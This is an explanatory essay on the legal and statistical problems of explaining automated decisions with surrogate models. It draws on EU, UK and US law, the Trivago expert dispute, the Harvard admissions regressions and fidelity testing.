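The Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation has to let the person understand which of her data the system used, and the company must provide it even if the system is complex. The Court reasoned that someone who doesn't understand why a decision was made cannot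 contest it effectively.

A formula fails this test because people can't follow it, while a surrogate is easy to follow but may describe a procedure that nobody applied. If the old model refused people by postal district, the bank's income rule would be concise, intelligible and consistent with every recorded decision, but it would not describe the principles "actually applied".

That doesn't rule out every surrogate. Any short account of a model with forty inputs leaves something out, and the Court quoted official guidelines under which organisations should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision. What matters is whether the surrogate simplifies the real procedure or substitutes a different one. A bank with a working model could change the applicant's income and postal district separately, confirm that the surrogate responds as the model does, and present the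 surrogate as a simplified description. It could not do this with only old records. The Court did not discuss surrogates, so national courts have yet to settle how much approximation they will accept.

The judgment gives more support to counterfactuals. The Court said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it left that decision to the Vienna court, so counterfactuals are not automatically enough. They are easiest to defend if they come from the system that made the decision. Once that system is gone, a statement such as "two years in the job would have been enough" is a prediction of what it would have done.

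CK's case also suggests a minimum test for surrogates. Dun & Bradstreet's account pointed to good credit, while the profile used by the phone company led to a refusal. The Court held that the company would have to explain how it obtained the actual result. By the same logic, if the bank's tree would have approved this applicant, the bank cannot use it to explain why she was refused, even if the tree matches 94% of other decisions.

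### Who checks the explanation, and who sees the secrets

The Vienna court worried that companies could give false explanations if people could not check them. The Court of Justice confirmed that people may check whether the personal data used about them are correct, but it did not expressly give them the means to test the explanation itself. An applicant could therefore discover that her file shows the wrong income and still have no way to find out whether income affected the decision.

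A company that says disclosure would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court rejected this rule because EU law requires a case-by-case decision.

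Under this arrangement, an authority could obtain other applicants' data and scores, which the applicant may not see, and test the bank's surrogate against them. It could also ask for the model. But the ruling gives authorities the task of weighing interests and sets no method for testing an approximation.

The Court also did not consider an organisation that no longer has its model. Since complexity is no excuse, a court may have little sympathy for a bank that discarded the only means of explaining its decisions. But the bank could not recover the model even if a court ordered it to explain a decision. It could disclose the applicant's data, her score and the cut-off, then offer its tree as a reconstruction and say where it might be wrong. It is uncertain whether that would satisfy Article 15.

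### A second right under the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on output from certain high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems for assessing creditworthiness, according to the law firm COBALT. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

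This right is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers cases in which an employee makes the final decision, but it may require less information about the model. The bank could describe the system's role without a surrogate by saying that the model scored the application and that a score above 0.20 led to refusal. The Act does not define "main elements", but if they include the factors that produced the score, the bank would need a way to identify those factors, and the doubts about surrogates would apply again. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so people refused by a machine alone will probably still rely mainly on the GDPR.

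In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed three sections of Chapter III. These sections contain the classification rules for high-risk systems and most of the duties attached to them. For systems listed in Annex III, the sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus neither amends nor postpones it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date of 2 August 2026 still stands. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the provisions not postponed began to apply on that date. Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026 and does not cover a refusal in March 2025.

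The right may have little practical effect for now. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system yet, though an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date in Chapter III only if the systems' designs change significantly after that date. Read literally, this could exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps an old scoring model. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the Omnibus's introductory text describes it mainly as relief for the systems' suppliers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their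 designs don't change.

People may also not know that there is anything to ask about. Article 26(11) requires organisations to inform people that they are subject to such a system. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this rule among the rights affected by the Omnibus, and the rule belongs to the postponed part of Chapter III. Until December 2027, a person may therefore have a right to an explanation but no right under the Act to be told that an AI system was involved.

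### British guidance on surrogates

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. Its courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but don't have to follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in Britain with looser rules. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. British courts have yet to settle whether this information must describe the procedure "actually applied", as it must in the EU.

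The ICO explicitly discusses surrogates in its guidance and treats them as a supplement to other explanations. It considers them useful for diagnosing and improving a model because they can expose bias and overfitting, which occurs when a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. It recommends measuring a surrogate's accuracy with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the original model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, but this measure has the same limits as any other overall fidelity figure.

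The ICO is more critical of local methods. Besides the problem of setting LIME's neighbourhood, it warns that both LIME and SHAP can become unreliable after barely noticeable changes to the system they approximate. It advises organisations to combine counterfactuals with other explanations, since counterfactuals treat the model as opaque and may leave harmful combinations of inputs undiscovered.

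The bank cannot conclude from this that a surrogate is lawful, or work out how accurate one would have to be. The guidance page now carries a notice that the 2025 Act's data protection provisions are in force, but its discussion of surrogates does not address them. Organisations can still use the technical advice, but they should not rely on the page for what the amended law requires.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

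American law sets a narrower requirement. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender usually has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send this notice. It cannot say only that she failed to reach the required score.

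According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can be enough to list "length of employment" without saying that two years in the job would have changed the result.

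The commentary allows various ways of choosing the reasons and describes two for scoring systems. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 10 points for time in her job, 20 for card debt and 30 for income, while people who only just passed averaged 25, 28 and 31. Her shortfalls are 15, 8 and 1, so time in her job and card debt are the main reasons.

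If every factor adds its points separately, Kernel SHAP with all applicants as its background set computes the same differences as the second method. The commentary also limits the choice of background, because any other method has to produce results substantially similar to one of these two, and neither compares the applicant only with other refused people.

These methods work better for scorecards than for models in which the effect of debt depends on income. Attribution methods can disagree about such models. The lender still has to name the factors it actually considered, but the commentary doesn't establish which attribution is right.

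The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, said in a 2022 circular that lenders must give specific reasons even if their models are too opaque for them to identify those reasons easily. It added that lenders who rely on after-the-fact approximations must be able to validate that those approximations are accurate, which may be impossible for some opaque models. In a 2023 circular, the Bureau warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one.

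In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so lenders should check the status of both circulars before treating them as its current policy. The requirement to give specific and accurate reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, because it comes from the statute, the regulation and its commentary.

A surrogate could therefore help an American lender choose the reasons, provided the lender checks them against the working model. The short deadline makes this check easier, since the model will usually still be running. A reconstruction from old records, like the bank's tree, would only weakly support the claim that the original notice was accurate.

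### False comfort

A legislator who requires explanations may get ones that sound right but are wrong. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call such explanations "fool's gold". They compare a surrogate to a court clerk who must tell a prisoner why the judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, sees that everyone who got parole had a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner he was refused because he had none. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone released that morning had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk could have given that as the reason.

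The prisoner might spend a year earning a diploma that makes no difference. A campaign group might attack the judge's reliance on diplomas and miss the real problem. Babic and Cohen argue that such explanations neither guide people's actions nor reveal the actual reasons, and that people who compare the explanations they were given will eventually stop trusting them.

Their example of an imaginary law school shows how an approximation can mislead someone. A neural network admits students based on an entrance test and their college grades, and a straight line approximates its decisions. The line and the network nearly match for applicants close to the average. For a student with a very high test score of 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, while the network requires at least 3.4.

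Babic and Cohen recognise that LIME would draw a different line for that student, but they regard this as further evidence of insincerity, because different applicants then receive different rules. This part of the argument is weaker, since even a readable decision tree may refuse one person for debt and another for a short time in the job. If the system treats two people differently, two different local explanations can both be accurate, and an explanation is at fault only if it is wrong about the person who receives it.

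The clerk is a better comparison for a bank that has lost its model than for one whose model still runs, because the clerk cannot make the judge decide the case again with a diploma added to the file. An investigator who can query the model can run that test and discard any reason that makes no difference to the decision.

Babic and Cohen want a strong presumption in favour of readable models, but they do not propose banning opaque ones, since some may be more accurate. They suggest that a stricter rule may be wise for criminal justice and for allocating scarce organs, even if it means some loss of accuracy.

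### Whether an approximate account is enough for a challenge

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose view Babic and Cohen discuss, argues instead that people need decisions to be justified under the rules of their community, and that the justification need not be the actual cause. A bank with an opaque model could justify refusing an applicant by citing her low income or short work history, provided that the facts are true and the reasons legitimate, but it could not cite her race.

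Babic and Cohen respond with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse. The reason is acceptable in each case, but the judge never applies it to white defendants. Hadfield's approach would similarly let the bank cite income and conceal its use of postal districts. It also fits poorly with the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and the American commentary, which both call for an explanation of what the decision-maker actually used.

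A better argument for accepting approximation is that an applicant can challenge a decision without a complete account of it. Suppose the bank's tree suggests that a short time in her job counted heavily against her, and her file lists five months when she has worked there for five years. She has a good reason to demand a correction and a new decision, even if the tree is wrong about many other customers. Glenn Rodríguez found an error on his COMPAS form but could not show that it had affected his score. A reasonably accurate surrogate might have given him an estimate of the effect and given a court a reason to order a recalculation.

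The same tree deserves less trust when the bank uses it to end the dispute. An applicant who relies on a surrogate is asking for further checks, which can expose a mistake, whereas a bank that relies on one is claiming to have told her what was "actually applied". If the bank wrongly gives low income as the reason, she may drop a justified complaint about postal districts, and nobody will run the check that would have revealed the error.

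## What happened when two experts brought rival models of one algorithm to court?

Two experts hired by opposing sides in a lawsuit to explain the same system can give opposite answers without either making a mistake. This happened in 2019 in an Australian case about hotel prices. Trivago runs a website that compares offers from online booking sites, and it claimed in Australian television advertisements that the site made it easy to find a hotel "for the best price". The national consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued Trivago for misleading consumers and won. The trial judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), describes the experts' disagreement in detail.

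For each hotel, Trivago displayed one offer in large green type, set apart from the others. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee each time a user clicked one of their offers, and they bid for position by choosing how much to pay. The ACCC claimed that Trivago selected the green offer mainly by the size of this fee. Trivago replied that the price of the room mattered more.

Both sides agreed on the algorithm's basic design. It calculated a score for every offer and gave the top position to the offer with the highest score. The score depended on the offer's price, the booking site's payment and ten other inputs, such as the hotel's past average price. One of the ten, the "priority modifier", adjusted the payment up or down. The algorithm did not use other features of an offer, such as free breakfast or free cancellation.

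### Two ways to measure importance

The ACCC's expert was Victor Bajanov of Quantium, a data analysis firm. Trivago's was David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard. They analysed Trivago's records of offers in four Australian capital cities on 9 December 2017, 3 January 2018 and 5 April 2018.

Bajanov did not have the algorithm's input weights when he wrote his first report, so he reconstructed the scoring rule from the data. Parkes had the real weights. The experts later agreed that price affected the score more than any other input on the first two dates, whichever weights they used.

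But Bajanov thought that the effect on the score was the wrong thing to measure, because most offers had no chance of winning. He compared this to a sprint. Age may explain much of the variation in running times across a large group of people, but it is less useful for predicting which of the fastest runners will win. Similarly, price might explain why hopeless offers scored badly without explaining why one competitive offer beat the others.

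He therefore fitted a surrogate to the outcomes. It was a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The surrogate predicted which offer would get the top position and estimated how much each input contributed to the predictions. Payment contributed far more than any other input, and price contributed almost nothing.

Parkes called this use of the model "critically flawed". He worked with the actual algorithm, changed the prices and payments in the recorded listings and measured how the changes affected which offer won. This was a form of replay, and it put price first:

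| Input | Importance in Bajanov's surrogate | Importance when Parkes changed the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Booking site's payment | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Price of the offer | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

The ranges cover the three dates. In the surrogate for 9 December, the highest adjusted payment among the competing offers had a further 21.0% of the importance, which brought the total for payment-related inputs to almost 90%.

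Parkes attributed the conflict to how booking sites compete. The algorithm penalised high prices so strongly that a site that wanted the top position had to match its rivals' prices. Payment then acted as a tiebreaker between offers that cost about the same. He gave the example of apartments in his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which all rent for similar amounts. Someone analysing which ones find tenants might conclude that natural light matters much more than rent, even though an apartment that isn't priced competitively gets no visitors.

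### Why both answers can be right

An invented scoring rule, much simpler than Trivago's, shows how this can happen:

$$\text{score} = \text{payment} - 5 \times (\text{price} - 100)$$

Suppose two offers for the same room both cost 100. Offer A comes with a payment of 2 and offer B with a payment of 1.

| Offer | Price | Payment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| A, after raising its price by 1 | 101 | 2 | −3 |

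Offer A wins. If a thousand listings look like this one, a surrogate can predict every winner from payment alone. Price never differs between the competing offers, so its importance in the surrogate is zero. But if A raises its price by 1, its score falls from 2 to −3 and B wins. To regain the top position at the higher price, A would have to pay more than 6, over three times as much as before.

The surrogate correctly identifies what distinguished the winners from the losers in these records. Changing the inputs instead shows what would happen if an offer's price or payment changed. Someone who used the surrogate's result to predict the effect of such a change would tell A that it could safely raise its price.

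Importance in observed data also depends on how much each input happens to vary. Suppose price and payment vary independently across a set of offers, with standard deviations (typical distances from the average) of $\sigma_{\text{price}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{pay}}$. The share of the variation in scores that comes from price is

$$\frac{25\,\sigma_{\text{price}}^2}{25\,\sigma_{\text{price}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{pay}}^2}$$

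If both inputs have a standard deviation of 1, price accounts for 96% of the variation. If competition reduces the standard deviation of prices to 0.1, price's share drops to 20%, although the scoring rule is the same. A gradient boosting model calculates importance differently, but it too can assign little importance to an input that hardly varies. So if such a figure changes from one year to the next, an investigator can't tell from that alone whether the company changed its algorithm or the booking sites changed their behaviour.

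### The joint report and the hearing

The experts exchanged four reports between May and August 2019, then met to write a joint report, dated 9 September, the day the trial began. The joint report covered nine questions, beginning with how the algorithm worked, and listed where the experts agreed and disagreed.

The joint report greatly narrowed the dispute over importance. Bajanov and Parkes agreed that the surrogate was a valid way to explain the outcomes observed on the three dates, and that Parkes's method was a valid way to find the effect of changing the inputs. Neither criticised how the other had carried out his analysis, but they still disagreed about which question mattered for the case.

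The experts gave evidence together, in closed court because the details of the algorithm were commercially sensitive. On each of the nine questions, both made a short opening statement and then answered counsel's questions. Limited cross-examination of each expert followed. This format let Justice Moshinsky hear both experts on one point before moving to the next. His published reasons do not expressly refer to the confidential material.

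Although each side had chosen and called its own expert, the judge found that both had given their opinions independently. It emerged only during the oral evidence that a firm called Keystone Strategy had given Parkes substantial help with his reports. The judge said the reports should ideally have described the firm's role, but he was satisfied that Parkes had checked its work and that the opinions were his own.

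### Why the judge did not have to choose

The judge decided he did not need to prefer one method, since both answers could help him. He had to decide whether Trivago had misled consumers, which did not depend on whether price or payment ranked first. Even on Parkes's figures, payment had at least a third of the importance, which was enough for the judge to call it "a very significant factor".

He could also rely on facts that the experts agreed on:

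- In 66.8% of listings, the offer in the top position was not the cheapest.
- In 95.9% of those listings, the top offer came with a higher payment than the cheapest one.
- When a dearer offer beat the cheapest one, the difference in payment explained the result more than any other factor.

The first two are simple counts that anyone with the data could make and check without a surrogate. Parkes said the third didn't require elaborate analysis either. Price and payment were the inputs that mattered most, so if a more expensive offer won, the reason would generally be its payment.

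The 66.8% figure covers every offer in the data, including those that Trivago never displayed because the booking site's payment was below a minimum. Excluding the hidden offers could only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. Many price differences were also tiny. The top offer cost the same as the cheapest in 33.2% of listings and was within 1% of it in 63.1%, which supports Parkes's point that offers bunched together on price.

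In 11.3% of listings, however, the top offer cost over 10% more than the cheapest. The judge questioned whether payment could be called a "tie-breaker" when the price gap was substantial. The invented scoring rule also lets a more expensive offer win. An offer that costs 101 and comes with a payment of 8 scores 3, so it beats both A and B at 100. The payment makes up for the higher price rather than settling a tie.

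Trivago had already admitted that its advertising about the lowest rates was misleading until April 2018. The judge held that hiding some offers was enough to make this advertising misleading, because the cheapest offer sometimes did not appear. He did not need either model of the algorithm to reach that finding.

### The score that neither expert could analyse

Trivago also argued that the green offer was often better in ways other than price. This argument relied partly on a "landing page score", which was closely related to the priority modifier. Trivago had told booking sites and the ACCC that this score measured the quality of the web page users reached after clicking an offer.

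Neither expert had been able to analyse how Trivago calculated the score. Parkes knew what the company had written about it and said his conclusions depended on those statements being true. No Trivago employee gave evidence, and the judge refused to accept that the score worked as described. He added that even if the score did measure a web page's quality, it would give no information about the quality of the hotel offer.

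An expert can have an algorithm's weights and still not know what one of its inputs means. Parkes could say how the priority modifier affected the ranking, but not whether it rewarded good web pages.

Parkes also tried to show that high payments were a sign of better offers. In July and August 2019 he searched Trivago's website three times and found 85 listings in which the top offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. He compared the two offers in each listing on five features, including breakfast, Wi-Fi and free cancellation. The statistically significant differences all favoured the top offer. Since the algorithm ignored these features, he inferred that booking sites paid more for better offers and that the ranking reflected offer quality through those payments.

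Bajanov accepted Parkes's statistics but not the inference Parkes drew from them, because neither expert knew how booking sites decided what to bid. The result was consistent with Parkes's explanation but did not show that it was true. The judge agreed with Bajanov. The judge also noted that Parkes had left out the offers that Trivago hid and had not estimated what the extra features were worth. A traveller might get free Wi-Fi with the more expensive room and still be worse off.

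### The appeal

Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal in November 2020. In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), they addressed the objection that Bajanov's surrogate was irrelevant because it examined only the algorithm's results, not the algorithm itself. They said Trivago had given no convincing reason why a court could not draw inferences about an algorithm from its outcomes.

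That answer was sound for the claim that payment mattered a great deal, which Parkes's own analysis supported, but it would be wrong as a general rule. In the small example, no one could learn from listings with equal prices, however many there were, that the scoring rule subtracts 5 points per unit of price.

Trivago also argued that the ACCC had failed to prove that payment was the primary factor. The judges replied that the ACCC did not have to, because it had also alleged that the algorithm gave payment significant weight, and the evidence established this. But they accepted that payment was the primary factor in the many cases where prices bunched together. After the trial, the ACCC's chair, Rod Sims, had said in a published statement that Trivago's rankings were "based primarily on" what booking sites would pay, which went further than the trial judge's finding.

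The appeal judges also noted that Trivago knew how its algorithm worked but had called none of its staff as witnesses and had not given its own expert everything he needed for a full analysis. They denied that this shifted the burden of proof to Trivago. The company had chosen to argue that payments reflected quality, and its evidence had not persuaded the trial judge.

In April 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay penalties of A$44.7 million. According to RNZ's *Australian court fines Trivago $45m for misleading customers on hotel pricing claims* (2022), the court estimated that consumers had paid about $30 million more than they would have by always clicking on the cheapest offer.

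### Using the case in other disputes

The case is weak evidence that courts will trust surrogates. The judge did not rule that Bajanov's model was better than Parkes's method, and he could have found against Trivago without the model. The judge's account of the surrogate gives no fidelity figure, so a reader cannot tell how often it predicted the real winner. Both experts had far more information than most people who challenge an algorithm, including Trivago's own data and written descriptions of the code. Their data came from only three days, though the dispute covered almost three years. The case also concerned a general pattern across many listings, not the reason for a single decision.

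The distinction between the two questions applies well beyond this case. In SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* (2020), the lawyer Peter Leonard warns that the factors driving an algorithm's results in use may differ from those its design suggests. A company that checked only its scoring rule could conclude that price came first and overlook how often payment decided the winner.

The bank in the loan example faces the opposite risk, because it has only past decisions. Suppose nobody with a past bankruptcy applied for a loan because everyone knew the old model would refuse them. The bank's 60,000 records would contain no bankruptcies, and a surrogate fitted to them would give bankruptcy no importance. This would correctly describe what separated approved applicants from refused ones, but it would badly mislead a customer who asked whether going bankrupt would affect her chances.

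## How can the parties, or a neutral third party, settle on an acceptable proxy?

The judge in the Trivago case could decide it without choosing between the two experts' models. In other cases, the claim depends on which model the court accepts. American courts faced this problem long before AI, in lawsuits about pay and college admissions. Nobody can rerun an admissions committee or look up the weights an employer gives to experience, so experts fit a regression to past decisions and use it as a surrogate for the people who made them.

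### Missing inputs in a salary dispute

The leading precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), which concerned alleged racial discrimination at the North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Petitioners* (1985) argued that Black employees still earned less than white employees in the same jobs because of a state policy from before 1965.

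The regression in the case predicted salary from race, education, length of service and job title. It estimated that in 1975 a Black employee earned $395 a year less than a white employee who matched on the other three. An appeals court refused to accept it as proof because it left out other measurable influences on pay. The Supreme Court disagreed. Schachtman Law's *Confounding in the Lower Courts* quotes its reasoning: "Normally, failure to include variables will affect the analysis' probativeness, not its admissibility." The Court accepted, however, that some regressions may be too incomplete to admit.

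The Extension Service had listed other factors that affect pay, but had not shown that the gap disappeared once someone accounted for them. Under *Sobel v. Yeshiva Univ* (1988), a ruling by the Second Circuit federal appeals court, the question is whether including the missing factors "would weaken the showing of a salary disparity". The parties can calculate this in the same way as the effect of the missed payments that the bank's table left out. Suppose each year of experience with an earlier employer added $100. To explain the whole $395, white employees would need almost four more years of it than Black employees with the same education, service and job title. The employer can check this in its personnel files.

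Schachtman Law criticises the Court for asserting its rule without justifying it, and notes that the ruling came before stricter standards for expert evidence. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that a 2023 amendment to the current standard, Federal Rule of Evidence 702, spelled out the burden of proof because many courts had treated the rule's requirements as matters of weight. An expert who presents a surrogate in federal court must now expect the judge to ask first whether the method is more likely than not reliable. Experts still argue over missing inputs, though. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, gives the example of a lawsuit against a cartel in which the plaintiff's expert estimates how much the cartel raised prices, and the defendant's expert replies that the regression omits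 several factors that determine the price.

### Two models of Harvard's admissions

Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a non-profit group, sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian American applicants. The economist Peter Arcidiacono modelled Harvard's decisions for SFFA, and the economist David Card modelled them for Harvard. Both had detailed admissions data, but they made different choices about how to use it. Judge Allison Burroughs compared those choices in her 2019 ruling:

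| Choice | Arcidiacono | Card | The judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited athletes, children of graduates or staff, and people on the dean's or director's list | Left out | Included | Include them |
| Harvard's "personal rating" of each applicant | Left out | Included | Consider both versions |
| Different effects of race for disadvantaged applicants | Allowed | Not allowed | Allow them |
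| Six years of admissions | One model for all years | A separate model for each year | Separate models |
| Parents' occupation, intended career and staff interviews | Left out | Included | Include them |

Arcidiacono found a statistically significant penalty for Asian Americans. Card found a slight negative effect that was not statistically significant, and in some years the effect was positive. The judge called both approaches econometrically defensible.

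The special categories in the first row supplied about 30% of the students Harvard admitted. Arcidiacono acknowledged that Asian Americans in these categories faced no discrimination, and his rebuttal report in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* called including them an error. If only ordinary applicants face a penalty, a model that estimates one effect of race for everybody will understate it. One solution is to let every effect differ between the two kinds of applicant:

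$$Y_i = \alpha_s A_i + X_i\beta_s + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is the strength of application $i$ as Harvard judges it, $A_i$ is 1 for an Asian American applicant and 0 for a white one, and $X_i$ holds the other recorded characteristics. The subscript $s$ shows whether the applicant belongs to a special category, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers unrecorded factors. Arcidiacono estimated the effects only for ordinary applicants. Card used the same $\alpha$ for ordinary and special applicants, with extra terms for advantages such as being a recruited athlete. Judge Burroughs preferred Card's approach because everyone went through the same basic process and she thought it unlikely that Harvard would discriminate against one kind of Asian American applicant and not the other. That second reason is a judgement about Harvard's behaviour, which can't be tested by counting admitted athletes.

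The personal rating was harder to deal with. Admissions officers based it partly on essays and recommendations. If they marked Asian Americans down because of race, a model that includes the rating understates the discrimination. But a model without it wrongly attributes differences in the rating to race if they reflected real differences in the files. In his rebuttal report, Card argued that the rating was an important factor in admissions and that nothing justified leaving it out.

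Arcidiacono also modelled the rating itself, and estimated that an average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a strong rating, compared with 21.6% if Harvard had ignored race. Harvard offered no competing model of the rating. The judge accepted that the gap was statistically significant but thought the model overstated the effect of race, because it left out much of the information in the essays. She also noted that among applicants with the same high academic score, about 43% of white students and 37% of Asian Americans had very strong recommendations. She concluded that slight unconscious bias was possible, but that most of the gap probably had other causes.

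In *Students for Fair Admissions v. President & Fellows of Harvard* (2020), the First Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision. The appeal judges drew a "clear and important distinction" between race correlating with the rating and race influencing it, according to The College Fix's *Harvard admissions is not biased against Asian Americans, appeals court rules*. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's open use of race in admissions but did not choose between the two models.

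The statistical argument has continued. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) estimates that typical Asian American applicants would be 19% more likely to be admitted, an increase of about one percentage point, if Harvard treated them as white. Including the personal rating in the analysis cuts this penalty by less than half, so the rating alone doesn't seem to explain why the experts disagreed. Arcidiacono and Kinsler had both worked for SFFA on the case.

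Judge Burroughs also relied on evidence from outside the models. Admissions officers testified that they did not use race in the personal rating and had seen no discrimination.

### Mortgages without credit scores

In 2021 The Markup, an American news organisation, published a regression analysis of more than two million mortgage applications from 2019. It found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants with similar recorded finances. Lenders' associations objected that the analysis left out credit scores. The Markup could not include them because the government, which collects the scores from lenders, removes them from the public data.

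Omitting credit scores from the analysis could make race appear to affect refusals when it does not. Suppose lenders refuse 24% of people with low credit scores and 4% of everyone else, whatever their race. If 5% of white applicants and 25% of otherwise similar Black applicants have low scores, lenders will refuse 5% of the white applicants and 9% of the Black applicants. They will refuse Black applicants 80% more often, even though race has no effect on their decisions. The objection shows only that this is possible. Someone with the scores has to check whether the real shares are close to 5% and 25%.

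*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) used confidential data that included credit scores. The applicants' recorded risks explained most of the racial gaps in refusals, leaving one to two percentage points. Risks missing from the data explained at least some of that remainder. The lenders' objection therefore had merit, but the public could not have established this from the data it had.

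### Seven points to agree on

Most of these disputes were about choices that the parties could have discussed before anyone fitted a model. The bank and the refused applicant would need to settle seven of them:

| Point | What went wrong elsewhere | Terms the bank and the applicant might choose |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Trivago's experts answered two different questions | Which inputs did the model use to refuse her? |
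| The data | The mortgage analysis lacked credit scores | Every decision by the model version that refused her, with the inputs it received |
| The allowed models | Harvard's experts disagreed about which effects could differ between groups | Decision trees with at most 15 questions |
| The measure of error | The Trivago judgment gives no fidelity figure for the surrogate | Share of wrong decisions, with wrong approvals and wrong refusals also counted separately |
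| The required fidelity | The bank's first tree hid poor results for the self-employed | At least 95% overall and 90% in each named group |
| The contested case | Dun & Bradstreet's account of good credit did not fit the customer's refusal | The surrogate must refuse her too |
| The result of failure | The Extension Service named missing factors without testing them | An employee decides her application again without the model |

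This list generalises from a handful of disputes and is not an established standard. No court or regulator has adopted it as a test.

Agreeing on the question first can save the parties work on the other six items. They cannot tell from the bank's records whether its old model used income or postal districts, so even a high-fidelity surrogate fitted to those records cannot answer the question in the table. The parties could settle for a narrower question, such as which applicants the model tended to refuse, or look for other evidence, such as a surviving copy of the model at the supplier.

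The terms should also name the groups before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the bank could leave out a group for which its surrogate matches the model poorly, or the applicant's expert could search through hundreds of groups until one fell below 90% by chance.

### Does 192 out of 200 meet a floor of 95%?

Suppose a neutral statistician keeps 200 of the old model's decisions that neither side has seen. The bank submits a surrogate, and it matches 192 of them. Its measured fidelity is 96%, which looks like a pass. But a different 200 cases might have given a different figure, and the range of plausible values for the true fidelity is

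$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured fidelity, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.96$ and $n = 200$, the interval runs from about 92% to 98%. The result is consistent with a surrogate that meets the floor and with one that misses it, so the test has not established a fidelity of 95%.

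The bank would need at least 197 matches out of 200 to put the whole interval above 95%. If the surrogate's true match rate is 96%, the statistician would need about 1,800 cases to show that the rate is above 95%. The uncertainty is much greater for a small group. If 20 of the 200 applicants were self-employed and the surrogate matched 18 of them, its fidelity for the self-employed could plausibly be from 70% to 97%.

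The parties therefore have to agree which of them has the burden of proof. With 192 matches, the proxy fails if the bank must show that fidelity is at least 95%, but passes if the applicant must show that it is below 95%. Putting the burden on the bank makes more sense where the bank chose the model and kept the records, since it can usually supply more cases.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a surrogate passes by luck. A surrogate with a true fidelity of exactly 95% has about a 1% chance of matching 197 or more cases. If the bank submitted 20 such surrogates and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about one in six. The statistician should limit the number of submissions or use fresh cases each time.

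### Who decides

| Who | What they can see | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties' experts, working together | Whatever each side discloses | Each can find the other's mistakes | Both sides need to afford an expert |
| An expert appointed by the court | Whatever the court orders the parties to hand over | Neither side is the client | One person's choices may go unchallenged |
| A regulator | Data and systems it can demand by law | It can compare many companies and decisions | It may not take up a single complaint |
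| An independent auditor | Whatever its contract allows | It can test the system before a dispute, while it still runs | The company usually chooses and pays it |

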